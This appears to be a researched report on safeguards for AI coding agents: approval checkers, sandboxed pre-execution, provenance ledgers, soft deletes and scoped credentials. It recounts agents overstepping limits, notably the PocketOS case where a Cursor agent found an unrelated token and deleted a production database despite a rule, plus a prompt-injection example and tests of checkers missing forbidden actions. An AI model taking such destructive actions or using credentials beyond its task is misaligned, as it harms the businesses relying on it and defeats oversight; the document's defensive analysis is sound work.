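Claude Code's checker missed 54% of actions that went beyond the permitted scope (13 of 24), Qwen Code's missed 80% (28 of 35) and Codex's missed 93% (78 of 84). They also blocked 37%, 31% and 10% of permitted actions, respectively. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

These rates don't contradict Anthropic's, because for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the request nor the earlier tool results contained the rule that forbade them. A careful person could have missed those too. The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, such as "only files that belong to this user", and had the checkers judge the same actions again. The checkers also repeated their judgments with the original requests, so those rates differ slightly from the ones above.

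| Checker | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with an extra sentence stating the limits, none attempted a forbidden action. These sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be. But a firm can write down its standing limits once, for example that agents may delete only records the requesting employee owns.

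Stronger checking models didn't reliably do better. Claude Opus 5.5 had 1 miss in 24, but only because it refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. Even with the limits stated, Codex approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, because it rated them as only medium-risk.

Once the limits were clear, checkers did much better when they could see tool results. In a common test procedure that used nine models, they missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations when they saw only the job number, and 4% when they also saw the earlier results that named each job's owner. This is a reason not to hide all tool results from the checker, though showing them would let planted text reach it. As a compromise, trusted code could look up the owner and pass on only that fact. Claude Code already does something similar when it gives its classifier the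 project's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work.

### Judging a command by its effects

Some harmful commands look harmless even to a checker that knows the limits. The command `make clean` normally deletes temporary build files, but a project's own configuration determines what it deletes, and that may include the source code. In *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the researchers therefore built Caper, which runs a shell command before deciding whether to allow it:

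1. Caper saves a copy of the agent's container, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records changed files, reads of credentials and attempted connections.
3. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

The researchers tested it on 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command.

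| Approval method | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own system | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The comparison inside Claude Code is the fairest, because both methods used the same agent and the same approving model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic uses a different approving model, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure the product as sold. The report of effects matters more than the approver's strictness. Without that report, Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins and still let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm.

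Caper works only for shell commands whose effects stay inside the container, so it can't test sending an email or making a payment. A malicious program might also detect the test and delay any harmful action until afterward, and neither of the researchers' benchmarks includes such a program.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Hossain and colleagues study calls that look acceptable until someone compares them with earlier steps. In their example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a prompt that shows only this call gives the user no reason to refuse.

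The researchers' remedy is a ledger of consequences, in which trusted software records every tool call and tracks which files came from which data. If the agent builds a new file from several sources, the ledger links it to all of them, even if the agent used only some. Before a call with outside effects, the software compares the result with the user's original restriction and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation, or, if the records are incomplete, unknown.

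The ledger can be displayed to a person or used as a gate that blocks calls automatically. The display quotes the user's restriction and shows the file's history and the exact call. Just above the buttons, it shows the combined effect, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It leaves out the verdict, so the person still has to decide.

To test the display, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, for 960 decisions in total.

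| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, rather than from how the facts were arranged. The ledger and the full log contained the same facts, so the difference between them measures only the effect of arranging them differently. After statistical adjustment, the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the benefit of the arrangement is plausible but unproven. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either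 display.

The volunteers also had an easier job than the firm's employee, because half of their requests were harmful, compared with about one in 41 of the employee's. At the median speeds in the table, the employee would spend 55 minutes a day on 204 prompts with the short description and nearly two hours with the ledger, so a detailed screen is practical only if few tool calls require approval.

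The ledger had a much clearer effect as a gate. The researchers ran two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on tasks with and without attacks. The gate blocked both violations and unknowns.

| Model | Harm done, no gate | Harm done, with gate | Harmless tasks completed, no gate | Harmless tasks completed, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
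| Qwen3-8B | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The gate relies on the history of earlier steps. In a separate test, it detected 86% of violations that depended on those steps, but only 20% when the researchers removed its record of them. Attacks designed to get around the gate lowered the rate to 75%. Gaps in the records lowered it to 64%, and because the gate blocks actions when it can't determine whether they are violations, agents then completed only 77% of the harmless tasks. A firm whose tools run on several outside servers would probably have such gaps.

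Hossain and colleagues suggest that calls the software marks "unknown" should go to a person, with a note of the missing evidence, instead of being blocked. With complete records, the software returned "unknown" for 8 of 240 test calls, 6 of them harmful. An approver who saw only those calls would have few prompts to answer and good reason to read each one.

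## Undo periods and narrow credentials

Approvers miss some harmful calls and never see others, but the service that receives a call can still limit the damage. It can keep deleted data for a while so that someone can restore it, and it can issue credentials that allow only a few actions. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database because neither protection applied to its agent's call.

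### The PocketOS deletion

The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion happened on Friday, April 24. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
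2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway's API a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database.
5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

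The deletion took nine seconds. The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Cursor had instructed the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane asked why it had made the deletion, the agent replied that it had guessed only staging would be affected. The model wrote this explanation, which Crane calls a confession, after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the call. The deletion request itself is better evidence, and it confirms that the written rule did not stop the agent.

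Railway recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, say it took about 30 minutes once they were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

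### Where the two accounts differ

Railway published its own account the following Tuesday. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about what the agent did but disagrees about the backups and the tokens.

Before the recovery, Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on screen. The recovery proves that a copy survived. Still, Crane had good reason to think otherwise, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and he couldn't restore the surviving copy without the company's help.

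Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed and that this one had the broadest access, though he concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Each is partly right, because Railway could limit a token to one workspace or project but offered no API token that could only manage domains.

### A safeguard on one route

Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains that Railway's dashboard already let only administrators delete volumes, and they had to pass a two-factor check if they had set one up. Railway then waited 48 hours before destroying the data. The agent's call went through the API, which applied no second check and no delay to the same volume.

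Railway's staff knew about the gap. Eleven days earlier, a customer trying to fix a conflict between two volumes had deleted the wrong one through the same API call and asked for the data back in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee answered that the 48-hour period covered only deletions made in the dashboard. The employee pointed to Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, which warns that the deletion is permanent, but that warning helps only callers who read it.

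An execution rail on one tool would have had the same weakness. If PocketOS had required approval for a delete tool on an MCP server, the agent's request from the command line would have bypassed that approval. A domain allowlist would also have let the request through if the staging work needed Railway's API. A check at the receiving service can cover all these routes if they all pass through it.

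The simplified code that Railway published for its dashboard deletions has a related weakness. It deletes a volume immediately if the request for a delay, the user's identity or the change's identity is missing. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default, because missing information leads to an irreversible deletion. A safer function would delay every deletion unless the caller had a separate permission to skip the wait.

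Railway closed the API gap within a week, but there was still another way to lose data permanently. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in May that they had accidentally replaced a production volume. According to the reply on Railway's forum, a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours but a wiped one could not. An administrator should therefore list every operation that removes data, including wiping, overwriting, deleting the whole project and dropping tables through the database's own connection, and test each one on something expendable.

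### How a soft delete works

A soft delete is a deletion that someone can undo until a waiting period ends. In Railway's version, the software does the following:

1. It records a time 48 hours ahead at which it will destroy the volume.
2. It emails the administrators, with a link for restoring the volume.
3. It waits for a cancellation or for the period to end.
4. If someone cancels, it clears the recorded time and restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data.

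If the process itself fails, the software clears the recorded time, so an error leaves the data in place.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same delay for deletions through the API. The company also began delaying the deletion of the backups, because an undo has to restore everything the deletion removed. If the office firm's delete tool removes customer 4172 and eleven open orders, the undo must restore the orders as well as the customer.

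The waiting period should be longer than the longest time that nobody is checking the system. If an agent deletes a volume at 17:00 on Friday and staff return at 09:00 on Monday, they have been away for 64 hours, so a 48-hour period would end before they got back. People notice a missing production database sooner than that, but they may take longer to notice a missing customer record, so the firm might keep deleted records for a month or more. This costs little because the records are small.

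The reply to a soft delete can also mislead. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon, a customer, describes deleting a volume, receiving the answer "deleted" and still finding the volume in the list. meirelon tried four other ways of removing it before learning that the first deletion had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour period. An agent could easily do the same and end up running a more destructive command. A reply saying that the volume is queued for deletion, and giving the date, would prevent this.

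Retained data also takes up space. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous Railway customer with a free account couldn't reinstall a service because the old volume still counted towards the account's limit. The customer asked for a way to force the deletion. If the service offers one, forcing a deletion should require a permission that the agent doesn't have, or an agent that meets the same error will use it. Lending the customer some extra space for two days is safer.

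### Staged changes and deletion protection

Railway's dashboard also stages changes, listing what will differ and applying nothing until someone deploys the list. *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, May 2026) reported that Railway's own agent had erased a volume while investigating a crash. The screenshots showed that the agent had only staged the deletion, which was then discarded, so the data should still have been there.

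Staging works only if the credential the agent uses to stage a change can't also deploy it. Otherwise the agent makes two calls instead of one, much like a model that fills in `confirm=true` itself.

With deletion protection, a service refuses to delete a resource until someone turns the protection off. Alexey Grigorev, who runs a site for online courses, adopted it after Claude Code destroyed his production database through Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from configuration files. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also destroyed the recovery snapshots. Grigorev had combined a new website with the existing setup to save a little money, against Claude's advice to keep them separate.

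*How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata) describes how Amazon's support staff restored the database, including a table with 1,943,200 rows. While they worked, Grigorev turned on deletion protection, added backups in separate storage and moved Terraform's record of existing infrastructure off his computer. Deletion protection stops a mistaken command, but an agent could read the error, turn the setting off and try again, so the agent's credential must not allow it to change the setting.

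### Backups that the agent can't delete

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credential can't delete it. Many backups don't meet this condition, because the commands that manage a database often manage its backups too. Railway's API, for example, has an operation for deleting a backup.

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes three kinds of copy for Postgres, a widely used database:

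- **Volume backups** are snapshots at fixed times. They help after a bad update but disappear if someone wipes the volume.
- **Point-in-time recovery** keeps a continuous log of changes in separate storage, so the customer can return to the minute before a mistake, within about four weeks.
- **Exported copies** are files that the customer creates and can store anywhere. Railway says that only those kept offsite survive the deletion of the volume or project.

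The guide suggests sending the exported copies to a separate storage area at Railway or to another company. Using another company is safer, because a token with access to the whole Railway account could presumably delete the storage area too. The program that makes the copies needs permission to add files but not to remove or replace them.

Railway also advises customers to practise a restore and write down how long it took and how old the copy was. If a customer exports its database at 03:00 every day and an agent deletes the database at 17:00, the customer loses 14 hours of data.

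### Actions without an undo

A soft delete can be undone because the service still holds the data. Once an email has reached someone else's server, the sender can't remove it. A refund usually depends on the recipient's cooperation, and a company can't take back customer data that a stranger has copied.

The service can delay the effect of some of these actions. The firm's mail tool could hold every message to an outside address for ten minutes so an employee can cancel it, and its payment tool could schedule transfers for the next morning. A delay stops a mistake that someone notices in time, but it doesn't suit urgent messages.

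An undo period doesn't help once data has leaked. A leaked password is a partial exception because its owner can replace it, but that doesn't retrieve anything a thief has already read. Datta (2026) warns in *Railway's security incident* that creating a new connection string with the database company Prisma leaves the old one working. For leaks and other actions that can't be undone, the useful controls come before the call, and one of the strongest is a credential that doesn't permit the action.

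### Railway's four levels of access

Railway's *Public API* lists three kinds of token, plus OAuth. The last column gives an estimate of what each would have done in the PocketOS case.

| Access | What it reaches | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access, in every workspace | None; the agent found a token of this kind |
| Workspace token | One workspace | None, if production was in that workspace |
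| Project token | One environment in one project | Blocks it if issued for staging; probably not if issued for production |
| OAuth | The workspaces or projects that the user selects, as viewer, member or admin | Blocks it at viewer level, or if the user didn't select that project |

Whether a project token would have helped depends on what it was needed for. Crane needed to manage domains, presumably for the live service, so even a project token might have covered the production environment and its volume. He needed a token limited to specific operations, but as of December 2026, Railway's documentation still lists no such limit for API tokens.

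A firm can come closer to such a limit by giving the agent its own user account with a restricted role. According to Railway, a project member with the Editor role can deploy and change settings but can't delete services or the project. A token from that account can do no more than the account can. The firm should check that the role also blocks deleting and wiping volumes, since Railway's description doesn't mention those actions.

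Some of Railway's other controls require contracts too large for a small company. *Environment RBAC*, which hides production from ordinary members, is available only to Enterprise customers. *Guardrails* also requires a larger contract, and none of its three policies restricts deletion.

### Short lifetimes and hidden secrets

A credential left in a file is less dangerous if it expires soon. Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after an hour, so one that an agent finds the next day no longer works. The application may also hold a refresh token, which it must protect more carefully because it can be used to get new access tokens. A short lifetime doesn't stop an agent from misusing a token before it expires, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds.

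Ideally, the agent never holds the secret. Railway's remote MCP server uses OAuth, which leaves no API token on disk for the agent to find. Abdelwahab concludes that an agent limited to the server's predefined tools can't "go rogue". That holds only if none of those tools can do serious damage. The agent must also have no other credential within reach, because it might look for one, as PocketOS's agent did.

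A proxy can also hold the secret and add it to approved requests, as Claude Code's placeholder setting does, or it can accept only a token tied to the user's session, as in Cowork. Railway's API uses GraphQL, so the proxy would have to read the body of each request to tell whether it lists or deletes something, as it would with GitHub's GraphQL interface.

A narrow credential also works only if every system that receives it enforces its limits. In October 2026, an attacker broke out of the isolation around Railway's build system and stole a credential meant only for completing builds. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incident Report* that an internal task scheduler accepted it as proof that the attacker was a trusted client. Through the scheduler, the attacker could read records of other customers' builds, including some of their secrets. By the end, the attacker had obtained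 secrets from up to about 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total.

Railway had limited what the credential was for, but the scheduler didn't enforce the limit. An administrator should therefore test a narrow credential on actions it shouldn't allow, at every service that might accept it.

### How often agents cause such damage

The largest published collection of such accidents comes from Cyera, which sells data-security software and so benefits from concern about them. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, from sources including incident databases, the security press and online forums. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to select and group the relevant cases, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases. In 188 of them, an AI system harmed an organisation without any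 outside attacker.

The collection includes 65 deletions of data or code, enough to show that PocketOS's accident wasn't a freak event. It can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident or how many accidents went unreported. The three categories of damage add up to 218 cases, which matches neither total, and Cyera doesn't explain the difference. Its entry on PocketOS says that some data was permanently lost, although Crane and Railway had reported the recovery a month earlier. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry does mention that Railway helped recover data.

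### Who should have prevented it

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cursor had advertised protection against destructive commands, and he argued that a system prompt can't be the only safeguard. When critics said he was blaming everyone but himself, he compared the missing protections to car airbags that a customer had paid for but didn't exist. He accepted one fault, according to PC Gamer: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer."

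Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that permitted everything. Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. Grigorev took the blame for his own accident. One theme of Rootly's interview about it, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, is that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

PocketOS, Cursor and Railway could each have prevented or reduced the damage. PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent and stored its own backups elsewhere, and Cursor could have held the command for approval. Crane doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands. But Railway's change had the widest effect, because it protects every customer, whichever agent they use. It would also have saved the volume that a customer deleted by mistake on April 13.

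Railway's best defence is that it built its API for automation. Deployment scripts run at night with nobody present, and they rely on the API to carry out any request with a valid token. Crane first demanded a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message or typing the volume's name. But an agent that can look up the name can also type it, and a text message would leave the scripts waiting for someone to respond.

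Undo periods and narrow credentials avoid this problem because neither needs a person at the moment of the call. Someone chooses a token's scope when creating it, and someone can undo a deletion afterwards. Railway's fix didn't require changes to scripts because the API still responds immediately and only the permanent deletion of the data is delayed.

Some scripts need to destroy data immediately, such as those that create and remove hundreds of test databases a day. The service can let the owner mark a volume as temporary when creating it, and skip the undo period only for those volumes. An agent must not be able to add the mark later. The service can require step-up authentication to destroy any other volume before the undo period ends, which is reasonable because a person will nearly always be making the request.
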